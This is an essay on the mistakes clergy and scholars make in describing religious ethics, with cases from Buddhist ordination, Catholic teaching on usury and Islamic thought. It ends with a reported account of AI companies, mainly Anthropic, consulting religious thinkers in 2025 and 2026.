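On 22 October 2009, four women received full ordination at Bodhinyana, a monastery near Perth in Australia. Its British-born abbot, Ajahn Brahm, had trained in Thailand under Ajahn Chah, and Bodhinyana was a branch of Ajahn Chah's monastery, Wat Pa Phong. On 1 November, a meeting at Wat Pa Phong excluded him from its group of monasteries.

Forest Sangha's *Report from Wat Nanachat regarding Wat Pah Pong decision* (2009) says that for most of the senior monks, the intellectual argument about the ordination's validity "is not the point." They thought Ajahn Brahm had broken his commitments to the Thai sangha's governing council, which did not recognise such ordinations. He had also agreed to host a meeting of abbots on the subject that December, but concealed his plans for the ceremony until a week before it took place. His supporters disagreed with this account,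 and an article in the magazine Lion's Roar says the group expelled him mainly because he refused to call the ordination invalid.

Even a conclusive article on the Vinaya would not have answered the charge of bad faith. But the penalty was limited. As one monk observed on Bhikkhu Blog (2009), nobody questioned that Ajahn Brahm was still a monk, and his monastery had lost only its branch status. *A Statement of Support for Ordination of Four Bhikkhunis*, by Insight Meditation Teachers in Australia, welcomed the ordination. Their support may have encouraged the nuns, but it gave the teachers no say in a meeting of Thai monks.

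In Sri Lanka, Welimada Dhammadinna, a nun of the Dambulla chapter, wanted an identity card that called her a bhikkhuni. Officials offered "sil matha", a term for women who keep precepts without full ordination. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for her by two to one. The Sunday Times' *Sound and fury over the ‘Bhikkhuni Sasana’* quotes the majority's view that courts "should not decide ecclesiastical matters" and reports its finding that officials had discriminated by siding with some chapters against hers. The judges also asked why the chief monks, if they had authority over the Dambulla chapter, had let it ordain nuns for some fifteen years.

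LankaLaw's *Fundamental Rights application concerning religious identity and gender equality* reports that the dissenting judge thought the word "bhikkhuni" on a state document could misrepresent the applicant's religious status, since the main chapters opposed the revival of bhikkhuni ordination. Both sides wanted the state to stay neutral or defer to the sangha, but officials still had to describe her in some way on the card. The ruling settles what officials must print, but it does not require monks who reject the ordination to accept it.

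Bhutan's chief abbot, the Je Khenpo, ordained 144 women in June 2022 without waiting for the Tibetans to agree. He ordained another 265 in November 2025, almost half of them from abroad, according to Tricycle's *Bhikshuni Lineage Restored in Bhutan*. Lion's Roar's *Women Receive Full Ordination in Bhutan For First Time in Modern History* notes that monks conducted the 2022 ceremony without nuns, one of the methods the Hamburg panel had recommended. The Karmapa, who heads another Tibetan school, had chosen a different method in 2016, through Dharmaguptaka nuns.

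Opponents in the Tibetan clergy say an ordination by monks alone is invalid. Religion Watch's *Tibetan Buddhist women's ordination* (2024) reports silence from Dharamsala, where the Dalai Lama lives. After twelve years the new Bhutanese nuns should be senior enough to ordain others, but anyone who rejects their ordination will presumably reject any they perform.

### Whether Buddhism has a theory of ethics

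The monks who argued over ordination had a code to consult, but scholars who ask what Buddhists think makes an act right have many precepts, stories and lists of virtues and hardly any theory. Tilakaratne, a Sri Lankan scholar of Buddhism, finds an early use of the word "ethics" for the Pali canon in the title of a 1900 English translation. Georges Dreyfus, who earned the monastic geshe degree before becoming an American professor, writes in an abstract reprinted by the Journal of Buddhist Ethics (2025) that Tibetan traditions had substantial ethical systems but did not reflect systematically on the nature of ethics.

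Damien Keown, a British scholar, argued in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992) that Aristotle's ethics is the closest Western theory to Buddhist ethics. In his view, virtues such as generosity and compassion are part of enlightenment as well as a way of reaching it. He opposed scholars who took the Buddha's simile of the raft to mean that an enlightened person leaves morality behind.

Charles Goodman, an American philosopher, reads some later Indian texts as consequentialist, meaning that an act's results decide whether it is right. *Consequentialism, Agent-Neutrality, and Mahāyāna Ethics* (Goodman 2013) relies especially on Śāntideva, an eighth-century monk. Śāntideva argues that if there is no lasting self, my pain is no better a reason to act than anyone else's. He also tells compassionate people to break Buddhist commitments when this would have good results.

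Asaṅga, an earlier Indian monk, discusses someone on the path to becoming a Buddha who sees a robber about to murder many people. Asaṅga allows this person to kill the robber if he acts from compassion and accepts that he may go to hell for it. Goodman can point to the lives saved and to the robber's escape from the karma of mass murder. Keown's supporters can reply that Asaṅga cares about the killer's state of mind and does not allow just anyone to kill because it would save more lives.

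Anyone who reads Sanskrit can check that Asaṅga permits this killing. Calling him a "consequentialist" goes further, because the label also implies answers to cases he never discussed. In *The Dalai Lama and the Nature of Buddhist Ethics*, Vélez de Cea (2013) applied Goodman's own test for consequentialism to the Dalai Lama and instead found a form of virtue ethics with several independent values.

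In 1996 Charles Hallisey, an American scholar of Theravada literature, doubted that scholars should be looking for one theory, because he thought they were imposing uniformity on a varied tradition. Schilbrack (2010), in *Theravāda Ethics*, objects that Hallisey describes his alternative both as many theories and as no theory. Keown (2013), in *Some Problems with Particularism*, adds that the evidence for this variety is compatible with one underlying theory. That is true, but nearly any collection of stories is compatible with some theory, so it still has to be shown that Buddhists held this one. As *The Consequences of Consequentialism* (2014) points out, Keown himself has acknowledged that Buddhist traditions never developed an explicit theory.

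"Virtue ethics" and "consequentialism" are therefore etic categories. Scholars can use them to find patterns that Buddhists did not name, but they mislead when treated as instructions. In his work on medical ethics, Keown holds that Buddhists may not intend a patient's death, even out of compassion, but need not prolong life by every possible means. Hospital staff who had read only that Buddhism is consequentialist might expect Buddhists to accept a lethal injection to end great suffering. Staff cannot learn from either label what a particular patient believes.

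Some recent work starts from Buddhist terms instead. In *The Canonical Logic of Prosperity*, Koh (2026) criticizes writers on "Buddhist economics" for invoking compassion and moderation but neglecting the early texts' analysis of desire. He reconstructs an ethics of wealth from that analysis, comparing Pali texts with their Chinese parallels. Starting from Buddhist terms avoids one kind of distortion, but a modern author still assembles the system.

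### What monks wrote and what they did

The choice of text can also mislead. *Foundations of Buddhist Social Ethics*, from the Thai monastery Wat Nyanaves, criticises scholars who treat the *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century treatise, as the standard summary of Theravada ethics. The treatise is for monks engaged in intensive meditation, so someone who used it alone might think that Buddhists have little to say about families or government.

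In a 1991 article, the American historian Gregory Schopen argued more broadly that scholars of Indian Buddhism had inherited a Protestant assumption that true religion is found in scripture, and so discounted archaeological evidence. Inscriptions at early Indian sites name monks and nuns among the donors, though many scholars had described monks as owning nothing. Schopen also showed that the Mulasarvastivada Vinaya contains rules for lending money at interest and for dividing a dead monk's property.

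A rich monk does not by himself refute an ideal of poverty, because he may be breaking the rules. But these donors had their names carved in stone, and the code regulated loans instead of forbidding them all, which is good evidence that they saw nothing shameful in having money. A scholar who had read only the discourses on renunciation would have described the monks' ethics wrongly, and a modern monk who learned about ancient India from the same discourses might make the same mistake.

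### Meditation and modern Buddhism

Lay meditation teachers often draw their authority from experience. Robert Sharf, an American scholar of Buddhism, challenged this in a 1995 article. He argued that most monks in the past meditated little, and that the idea that meditative experience is central to Buddhism owes much to reformers in Japan and South-East Asia since the nineteenth century. He also noted that teachers disagree about which state a student has reached, and even about what the names of those states mean. A teacher's claim to enlightenment is a poor basis for settling an ethical dispute if teachers cannot agree on who is enlightened.

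David McMahan's *The Making of Buddhist Modernism* (2008) traces the wider movement to Asian Buddhists and Western admirers who drew on science, Protestantism and Romanticism. Many of the reformers were Asian monks and lay people defending Buddhism against missionaries, so, as with the Orientalism critique, it would be too simple to say that Westerners invented the movement. A practice of recent origin can still be Buddhist, but a teacher in California who says "Buddhism is about meditation" may be describing a movement little more than a century old and leaving out the millions of Buddhists who mainly give alms, chant and keep precepts.

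### Mindfulness without the precepts

In 1979 Jon Kabat-Zinn, an American biologist who had practised Zen and Insight Meditation, began teaching mindfulness to hospital patients in Massachusetts without asking them to become Buddhists. Companies and armies later offered similar courses. In "Beyond McMindfulness" (2013), Ron Purser and David Loy argued that such training had lost its ethics. They wrote that a sniper can pay close attention too, but that Buddhists distinguish right from wrong mindfulness by its intention. They also feared that companies would teach employees to cope with stress the companies had caused. Purser was a management professor and Loy a philosopher, and both had trained in Zen.

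In a 2011 article, Bhikkhu Bodhi showed that *sati*, the Pali word for mindfulness, is related to memory, and that in the early discourses mindfulness works together with right view and right effort. A meditator therefore has to recognise that some states of mind are harmful and abandon them. Many teachers instead define mindfulness as bare attention that makes no judgements. Bodhi challenged that definition, but he did not begrudge secular patients whatever they found useful in the practice.

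Kabat-Zinn argues in defence that teachers convey ethics through their conduct, and that hospitals already have professional codes. This argument is more convincing for hospitals than for armies. Bodhi is right about the early texts, and a company that advertises its course as the Buddha's teaching should have to answer him. Whether the course does harm is a question for psychologists. Michael Poulin and colleagues reported in 2021 that a short mindfulness exercise made people who saw themselves as closely connected to others more willing to help a charity, and people who saw themselves as independent less willing.

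## Typical errors of clergy and of scholars

A modern monk can overlook the loans and donations that Schopen found without being careless or dishonest. He studied the discourses on renunciation because they teach monks how to live, and nobody trained him to ask what earlier monks did with their money. Scholars' training and duties give them similar blind spots, so an outsider can often guess which mistakes to look for in each group.

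### One school presented as the whole religion

Clerics and jurists often present their own school's ruling as the teaching of the whole religion. Most of them trained in one school, and the people who consult them want one answer. A rabbi who tells a congregant that Jewish law forbids something does her no harm by leaving out rabbis she doesn't follow, but the same answer misleads a hospital whose Jewish patients may follow different rabbis. The Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America made this mistake when it called the rule against women leading men in prayer undisputed.

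An outsider can ask a cleric to name a respected authority who rules otherwise, then ask a cleric of another school the same question. The second step is necessary because some clerics don't know of any dissent.

### Usury and the claim that nothing has changed

Clerics also read present rulings back into the past. If a law comes from God, it seems that earlier authorities must have taught it too, and if clerics admit that one ruling has changed, people may ask what will change next.

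Christian teaching on usury is a well-documented case. John Noonan, a Catholic legal historian and American federal judge, studied it for decades. In *Development in Moral Doctrine*, Noonan (1993) describes a rule, in force from at least 1150 to 1550, that a lender committed a mortal sin by seeking, receiving or even hoping for anything beyond the sum lent. Popes, bishops and theologians all taught this, and three church councils condemned usury. One of them, the Council of Vienne, wanted anyone who persisted in calling usury sinless to be punished as a heretic. Pope Urban III treated Jesus's words "Lend freely, hoping nothing thereby" as a command.

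Lawyers kept finding new lawful ways to profit from credit. In the "triple contract", an investor put money into a merchant's business as a partner, paid the merchant to insure it, and sold him the uncertain profit for a smaller fixed one. Each agreement was defensible on its own, but together they gave the investor a safe return that looked very much like interest.

In the sixteenth century theologians re-examined lending contracts. Europe's economy had become more commercial, and bankers whom theologians considered otherwise decent Christians said their work was compatible with the faith. Theologians also began to look less at the loan and more at what the lender lost by not investing the money elsewhere. The Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto challenged the reading of Jesus's words on lending as a command. Rome took much longer. In 1745 Benedict XIV still condemned profit from the loan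 itself, though he allowed payment on other grounds. Roman offices did not tell confessors to stop troubling people who took moderate legal interest until the nineteenth century.

Bishop Bossuet, in seventeenth-century France, and Orestes Brownson, a nineteenth-century American writer, held that Catholic teaching never really changed and that only its expression improved. Noonan thinks nobody could believe this about morals. According to Commonweal, the modern Catechism still leaves readers with the impression that moral teaching does not change.

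Cardinal Avery Dulles reviewed Noonan's later book on these changes in *Development or Reversal?* (First Things). He argued that the Church had refined its teaching on usury for a new economic system, not reversed it. He said that the biblical rules protected the poor from the rich and that the Church still condemns exorbitant interest. Noonan had conceded part of this in 1993, when he wrote that the old rule still stands on a narrow reading, because a lender needs a just title to any profit, but that everyone now assumes the lender has one.

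The two men agree on most of the facts about usury but disagree about whether a teaching is its underlying principle or what it tells people to do. An outsider can avoid this dispute by asking how the Church judged the same act at different dates. A widow who left her savings with a banker for a guaranteed profit would have had to confess it as a grave sin in 1300, but not today. A priest who says the Church has never changed its teaching on usury may mean Dulles's principle, but most listeners will think he means that the Church still judges acts like the widow's as it did in 1300.

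Dulles also showed that Noonan had claimed a change that the evidence did not support. Noonan had quoted John Paul II's 1992 speech in Senegal as evidence that the pope had reversed the old acceptance of slavery. Dulles looked up the speech and found that the pope was talking about the slave trade, which earlier popes had condemned repeatedly. So a scholar's dates and quotations need checking too, preferably by someone with a motive to find errors.

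### Ethics reduced to law

Jurists may answer a question about how to live by saying what is forbidden, permitted or required. They trained in law, and a ruling is easier to apply and defend than advice about character. But a ruling that a son may let doctors turn off his father's ventilator doesn't cover how he should treat his brother, who disagrees. One can check for this error by asking what a good person would do beyond the legal minimum, and which books other than legal ones teach it.

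Shahab Ahmed, a Harvard scholar of Islam, argued in *What Is Islam?* that Western scholars share this habit with the jurists. He drew mainly on the lands from the Balkans to Bengal between about 1350 and 1850, where educated Muslims read the philosopher Avicenna, the Sufi thinker Ibn Arabi, and Hafiz, a fourteenth-century Persian poet who praised wine and love. Ahmed calls Hafiz's collected poems the most widely copied, memorised and recited book of poetry in Islamic history. Muhanna (2016) recalls his complaint that a student could earn an Ivy League doctorate in Islamic studies without reading it.

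Ahmed starts from the fact that these Muslims regarded philosophy and poetry as part of their religious life. They thought that God's truth lay behind the Qur'an as well as in its words, and that reason or mystical experience could reach it. If Islam is essentially law, most of this becomes marginal or even un-Islamic, though it was central to the lives of people who considered themselves good Muslims. Ahmed therefore defined Islam as the whole effort to find meaning in revelation. *Three More Questions about What is Islam?* (Thaver 2018) explains that law is then only one of several ways in which Muslims have interpreted revelation. The online journal Mizan reports his sharper charge that academic scholars adopted the "legal-supremacist" outlook of the ulama, the religious scholars of Islam.

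One of Ahmed's examples is the Mughal emperor Jahangir, who had himself shown holding a wine cup on a gold coin of 1611. Nearly all jurists forbade wine. Ahmed asks whether our idea of Islam lets us understand why a Muslim ruler would advertise his drinking on his coins.

Jahangir's memoirs complicate the example. He banned the making of wine although he had drunk it since he was eighteen, so he evidently accepted the prohibition as a rule for his subjects. Ahmed could reply that many philosophers and Sufis ranked people by their capacity for truth and thought the law was meant for the majority. That may explain the emperor's drinking, but a shopkeeper in Lahore who asked whether he could drink would still have been told no. A reviewer in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn fairly objects that Ahmed underplays how strongly one version of a faith can dominate an age.

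Ahmed is more convincing about matters that the law covers less fully. Mughal officials learned about justice, friendship and running a household from the *Nasirean Ethics*, a thirteenth-century Persian treatise by the philosopher Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, who drew a good deal on Aristotle. A mufti and a professor of Islamic law might both leave out this treatise if asked what Islam teaches about friendship.

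### The ideal stated as the practice

Clerics sometimes describe what adherents ought to do as if it were what they actually do. Part of their job is to uphold the ideal, and people hide their lapses from them. A priest who says that Catholics don't use contraception, for example, is stating a rule as a fact. Surveys easily reveal this error. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 8 per cent of American Catholics called contraception morally wrong.

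Clergy can also be less conservative than their congregations. PRRI's *Clergy and Congregations in a Time of Transformation* compares clergy and churchgoers in mainline Protestant denominations, such as the United Methodists. According to The Christian Post's *More mainline Protestant pastors lean left than churchgoers*, 79 per cent of the clergy supported same-sex marriage, against 72 per cent of white churchgoers. Axios' *Survey* (2023) reports that 73 per cent of the clergy and 67 per cent of the churchgoers opposed the Supreme Court's ending of the constitutional right to abortion. The difference in party loyalty was much larger. PRRI found that 49 per cent of the clergy were Democrats, against 24 per cent of the white churchgoers.

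The National Survey of Religious Leaders, conducted in 2019 and 2020, asked 846 heads of American churches to compare their politics with those of their congregations:

| Churches | Leader's views about the same | Leader more liberal |
|---|---|---|
| White evangelical | 74% | 12% |
| Black Protestant | 70% | about 15% |
| White mainline | 33% | 53% |
| Catholic | 28% | 53% |

These are the clergy's own estimates, and they concern politics, which is only a rough guide to moral views. But votes in the 2016 presidential election fit the same pattern. Among those who voted and disclosed their choice, 24 per cent of the priests supported Donald Trump, compared with 49 per cent of Catholics who attended Mass at least monthly. The survey reached too few rabbis, imams and other non-Christian leaders to show reliably whether they differ from their congregations in the same way.

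### Four errors of scholars

Scholars trained in old languages may treat the earliest text as the truest and later interpretation as decline. A discovery about an early text also makes a better article than a summary of current practice. Judges in British India did something similar when they looked for Hindu law in ancient treatises. In Judaism, Deuteronomy tells the Israelites to stone a stubborn and rebellious son, but the rabbis added so many conditions that, in one Talmudic opinion, no such execution had ever happened or ever would. A historian can say what Deuteronomy commands but would be wrong to report it as what Judaism now teaches. It helps to ask which later authority an adherent would consult, and whether that authority still applies the text.

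Another error is to prefer reformers and unusual figures. They are interesting, they often write in English, and many professors agree with them. A course on Islam that assigned amina wadud on leading prayer, but none of the jurists who rejected her view, would mislead students about what most mosques accept. Scholars who correct for this can make the mistake Lincoln described and treat the male elders' version as everyone's. Scholars should be able to say who follows the person they quote and name that person's most influential opponent.

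Scholars also sometimes respond to the question of whether an act is wrong by explaining who made the rule against it and whom the rule benefited, as if this meant the rule no longer applied. This suits academics who think that telling people what to do is not their job. In a 1966 article, Noonan compared the Church's authority on usury with its authority on contraception. The history of usury shows that a solemn, unanimous moral teaching could change in practice, but not that the teaching on contraception has changed, and Paul VI reaffirmed that teaching two years later. An outsider can also ask the scholar what someone who accepts the rule would now have to do. The scholar can answer without accepting the rule, like Raz's Catholic expert on rabbinic law.

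The remaining error is to report that believers disagree without saying which views carry weight. Scholars do this partly to avoid taking sides. A writer on the website New Age Islam calls it "lazy pluralism" to say that Islam is diverse without explaining what makes the different beliefs Islamic. If a Muslim asks whether he may earn interest at a bank, a professor can truthfully answer that Muslims disagree. It would be far more useful to tell him that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy rejected bank interest in 1985, that most specialists in Islamic finance agree, and that an academy at al-Azhar allowed fixed returns on bank investments in 2002. A professor who reports a disagreement should be able to say who holds each view, how many people follow them, and whether someone in the questioner's position may choose between the views.

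### What surveys of professors show

Religious critics often suspect that professors get religion wrong because they don't believe in it. Two surveys by sociologists measured belief among American academics, but neither gave separate results for religion departments. Neil Gross and Solon Simmons surveyed about 1,400 professors in 2006 and found that nearly a quarter were atheists or agnostics, while about half believed in God, some with doubts. Elaine Howard Ecklund surveyed nearly 1,700 natural and social scientists at elite American universities from 2005, and found that 34 per cent were atheists and 30 per cent agnostics.

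The little evidence available doesn't fit well with the suspicion that scholars of religion despise religious practice. Buddhistdoor Global's *The Secret Spiritual Lives of Buddhist Studies Scholars* describes a 2024 survey in which 58 per cent of 109 scholars and doctoral students prayed, meditated or took part in other religious activities at least weekly. Nearly two-thirds reported a spiritual or mystical experience, and more than half said such experiences had influenced their choice of field. Recruiting online may have drawn a disproportionate number of keen practitioners, although the researchers disguised the survey as a demographic questionnaire to prevent this. If the figures are roughly right, scholars of Buddhism are at least as likely to overrate meditation as to despise it.

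The Values in Scholarship on Religion project asked members of academic societies about their methods. According to the Center for Mind and Culture's *Values in the Study of Religion (VISOR) Project*, most rejected theological claims as academic evidence. Wesley Wildman, one of the project's researchers, more cautiously describes the respondents as "modestly aligned" with the secular academy on this point. The question was about evidence, so a devout historian could reject such claims too. None of these surveys tested how accurately scholars describe a tradition or compared their moral views with those of its adherents.

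### Which errors cancel

Asking both a cleric and a scholar works best when each has a reason to notice what the other leaves out. A historian can list the schools a cleric omitted and date a ruling that the cleric thinks is ancient. A jurist can tell a historian which commentary replaced the early text, and what a follower must do about a rule whose origins look suspicious. Averaging their answers doesn't help. If Dulles says the teaching on usury continued and Noonan says it was reversed, the outsider has to ask Dulles about Noonan's dates and Noonan about Dulles's principle, rather than conclude that the teaching half changed.

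Consulting both a cleric and a scholar corrects other errors only partly. A cleric can say which opinions carry weight among the people he serves, but he will probably overstate the weight of his own side's. A scholar's preference for reformers goes uncorrected if the scholar also recommends the cleric. A sociologist with survey data will correct a priest's errors about contraceptive use, but a scholar who works only on texts may know no more about practice than the priest does.

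The two advisers may also have had the same education. *Religion and the historical profession* (The Immanent Frame, 2009) observes that the careful study of Protestantism, Catholicism and Judaism in one field of history had come mainly from scholars who profess some version of the faith they study. It doesn't argue that belief prevents good work, but belief narrows the range of views, so a Catholic historian and a priest may overlook the same thing.

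Consulting both groups does not correct the errors they share. Western historians and Muslim reformers agreed for decades that the gate of ijtihad had closed, and their agreement made the claim look stronger than it was. If Ahmed is right, a mufti and a professor of Islamic law will also both give law too large a place. Someone who studies Persian poetry is more likely to notice this, as are anthropologists such as Webb Keane, who look at how people judge one another in daily life. In Iran, where many families keep a copy of Hafiz and open it at random for guidance, these researchers could start by asking what people hope to find there.

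## Whom AI companies have consulted, and in what capacity

AI companies could ask anthropologists such as Keane how people judge one another, but most of their publicly named religious advisers are clergy, theologians or philosophers. Nearly all the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) traces the consultations to the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah began contacting religious thinkers. Olah leads the company's research into what happens inside its models and attended the pope's presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, points out that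 two of the fifteen outside reviewers Anthropic thanks are Catholic clergy: Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, and Paul Tighe, who had signed the Vatican's 2025 note on AI.

In late March Anthropic invited about 15 Christians from churches, universities and business to its headquarters for two days. Four of them described the meeting to The Washington Post (2026). The topics included how Claude should answer people who are grieving or might harm themselves, how it should regard being shut off, and whether it could be a "child of God". Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names.

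The number of meetings in April is less clear. The Times describes a day of talks in San Francisco, followed by a dinner at which Olah sat beside Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar from Israel. On 30 April, staff from Anthropic and OpenAI met religious organisations in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, organised by the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon bodies among those present. Scientific American also mentions a late April meeting across several traditions, but its list of participants is so similar to the AP's that it may be describing the roundtable. Gizmodo asked Anthropic whether the roundtable and the March meeting belonged to one programme, but had no answer by the time it published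 *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions*.

That May, Anthropic said in its statement *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it had talked to "scholars, clergy, philosophers, and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups". It did not name the groups. In September the Times reported that Anthropic had brought in dozens of religious scholars from around the world and required many of them to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research.

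Other companies have disclosed much less. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), an Associated Press story from October, covers four of them in a single sentence, reporting that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican and that Microsoft has been vigorous in its religious outreach. Microsoft also signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles from the Pontifical Academy for Life, in 2020.

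### Clerics, philosophers and former engineers

Reports of these meetings name at least eight participants. Seven advised Anthropic, and Rabbi Diana Gerson attended the New York roundtable.

| Participant | Kind of authority | Other work or training |
|---|---|---|
| Brendan McGuire | Cleric (Catholic priest) | Former technology executive |
| Paul Tighe | Cleric (Catholic bishop, Vatican official) | Moral theology |
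| Mois Navon | Cleric (Orthodox rabbi) | Computer engineering; dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness |
| Swami Sarvapriyananda | Cleric (Hindu monk, head of the Vedanta Society of New York) | Lectures on consciousness |
| Diana Gerson | Cleric (rabbi) | Executive of the New York Board of Rabbis |
| Brian Patrick Green | Scholar of theology and technology, practising Catholic | Directs a university programme in technology ethics |
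| Meghan Sullivan | Philosopher of religion | Leads an initiative on ethics and AI at Notre Dame |
| Greg Cootsona | Head of AI and Faith, which advises technology companies | |

At least four of the eight are hybrids, but they differ from Heilman, who studied his own synagogue as a sociologist. McGuire, Navon and Green combine religion with knowledge of technology, while Tighe is both a bishop and a moral theologian. McGuire studied cryptosystems in Dublin and ran a trade association for computer memory cards before he became a priest, according to Observer's *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I* (2026). People like him can follow what Anthropic's researchers tell them, but they are unusual among clergy. A decisor in Bnei Brak who has never used a chatbot might raise different problems.

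As far as the reports show, none of the eight named participants took part as a jurist or as a historian or anthropologist of religion. The dozens of unnamed participants may have included such people.

The eight also include no Muslims. One of Anthropic's groups may well have been Muslim, but the company has not said so. Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT gets about 70 million requests about religion a week. The figures are for ChatGPT, not Claude, but a company that consulted mostly Christians would be badly prepared for this mix of requests.

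### What the companies wanted

Anthropic says it wants ideas about how good character forms, and that it is not trying to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. As Green understands it, the company cannot write a rule for every case, so it is "looking for what works" in giving the model a disposition to behave well.

This aim calls for experience in forming people's characters. An abbot who has trained novices for thirty years has it, and so may a psychologist or a scholar who has studied monasteries. A priest who has sat with many bereaved families probably knows things about grief that a programmer does not. But holding religious office adds nothing here, because nobody has to obey the advice and Anthropic can test whether it improves the model.

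A company might instead want an accurate account of what a tradition teaches, which calls for scholars of religion and for jurists from more than one school. Anthropic needs this too, since it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth. But the published accounts of the meetings contain little work of this kind. They describe conversations about souls, grief and children's use of chatbots, but not, for example, rabbis comparing Feinstein with Waldenberg on ventilators.

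The companies may also want endorsement. When the Christians met in March, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of Claude, and Green told the Post that some guests had at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies. Green and other Catholic scholars did file a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told the AP that he saw both earnest questioning and some public relations in the companies' outreach.

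Only an office-holder can endorse anything on behalf of a church, and the wording determines what is endorsed. In *Is AI Claude christian?* (Taboada Castillo, 2026), Tighe says that the Church should give people in the industry "moral backing for their desire to do good". This wording supports their intention without approving a product. The organisers of the New York roundtable want to go further and set norms that companies will abide by. For that they need representatives who can commit their institutions, and Gerson warned that religious communities have different priorities.

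According to the Times, Anthropic also used the meetings to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious, a purpose its May statement does not mention. Here the company was trying to influence its guests as well as learn from them. Navon noticed at dinner that Olah and his colleagues spoke of Claude as if it were a conscious being. Green told the Post that sentience had not been a core topic in March, so the meetings may have differed. Sarvapriyananda belongs to the Ramakrishna Order, whose monks had answered Kripal. Anthropic invited him to talk about consciousness as well as ethics. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes his view that there is "no clear answer" to what selfhood means for today's AI, or for human beings.

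Catholic teaching on machine consciousness is less open. In *NYT*, a summary of the Times story, the Catholic commentator Hale (2026) recounts that Olah saw the pope's encyclical in advance and proposed withdrawing from its presentation because of what it said about AI consciousness. Olah and his team also privately urged the pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. In the published text, the pope still denies that AI systems have experiences. A philosopher such as Brian Cutter can argue against that position in print, but only the pope could have changed the encyclical.

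### The scholars' objections

Keane told the AP that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book. He argued that this view suits religions based on scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that tries to extract moral principles from every religion may therefore favour those three and distort traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

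Anthropic can fairly deny that it wants a rule book. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and Tighe recalls that the company had decided for itself that rules were not enough. But Keane also objects to separating a religion's ethics from its rituals and relationships, and advice on character can separate them too. For example, a Benedictine novice learns patience by living for years with people who annoy him, and a paragraph about patience may not explain how he became patient.

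Masuzawa, whose book traces the idea of world religions to nineteenth-century Europe, told the AP that the people we call Buddhists and Hindus did not see their traditions as clearly bounded before European scholars arrived. In her view, everyone seems to have accepted religion as a way of mapping the world. An organiser who gives each religion a seat is mapping the world this way. That is often harmless, since the Hindu Temple Society of North America exists and can speak for itself. But the dispute over California's textbooks showed how easily a few organisations can be taken to represent all Hindus, even when Dalits disagree with them.

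Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI will homogenise traditions. He says a living tradition absorbs outside ideas organically, whereas AI often "just throws it all together". His objection applies best to a 2025 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. If two rabbis gave opposite rulings on a ventilator, an average of the two would not tell the family what to do, and neither rabbi would recognise it as his own. Altman has more recently called ascribing religion to models a "safety issue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman*), but that does not explain how ChatGPT should handle such disagreements.

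Anthropic's stated aim is different, because a model could describe each view in depth without blending them. A constitution cannot guarantee that Claude's answers will do this.

### Sincerity and accountability

Green and Sullivan answered a different complaint, that the meetings were for show. "It's not ethics washing," Green told Scientific American. He thought Anthropic was sincere, and said religious thinkers would soon spot a pretence and the backlash would be hard to recover from. Sullivan told the AP that Anthropic had engaged with religion more rigorously than other technology companies she had talked to. Its staff first explained their models in lay terms, then listened to questions and feedback. She compared the company's culture to that of a good college campus.

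All four participants who spoke to the Post thought the interest was genuine. Their agreement is some evidence that it was, especially since some had arrived suspicious. But people who suspect a company of ethics washing may decline its invitations, so the guests were probably more sympathetic than religious thinkers in general. Green's court brief also affects how much weight his testimony deserves, although he may have signed it because the meetings convinced him.

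Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is worth asking whether executives are sincere, and would look instead at what they do and what their business model rewards. She also worries that religious language can make people harder to reason with and give leaders more power over their followers. Green's reply doesn't answer her first point, since a sincere company may still ignore good advice when it costs money.

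Olah largely agreed with her about incentives. He told his audience at the Vatican that incentives would influence everyone in the industry, however good their intentions, and that the technology therefore needed critics outside the companies. In the official text of the speech, Olah (2026) asks religious communities, scholars and governments to look closely at what is happening.

Hale reports that David Decosimo, who teaches ethics and religion at the University of North Carolina, complained that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under confidentiality agreements while entertaining them lavishly. Companies have ordinary reasons to protect unpublished research, and the agreements did not stop everyone from talking, since the Times interviewed 20 people involved. But they may prevent a bishop or rabbi who has learned something troubling about a model from telling the people who rely on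 his judgement.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the outreach a distraction at best. In her view, companies had naively hoped to find universal ethical principles and turned to religion when they failed. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that talk of making AI good assumes companies should build it. An abbot's advice on character, even if it worked, would not address whether they should.

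### What happened to the advice

Anthropic has published one example of a consultation that led to an experiment. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, its researchers kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. The researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

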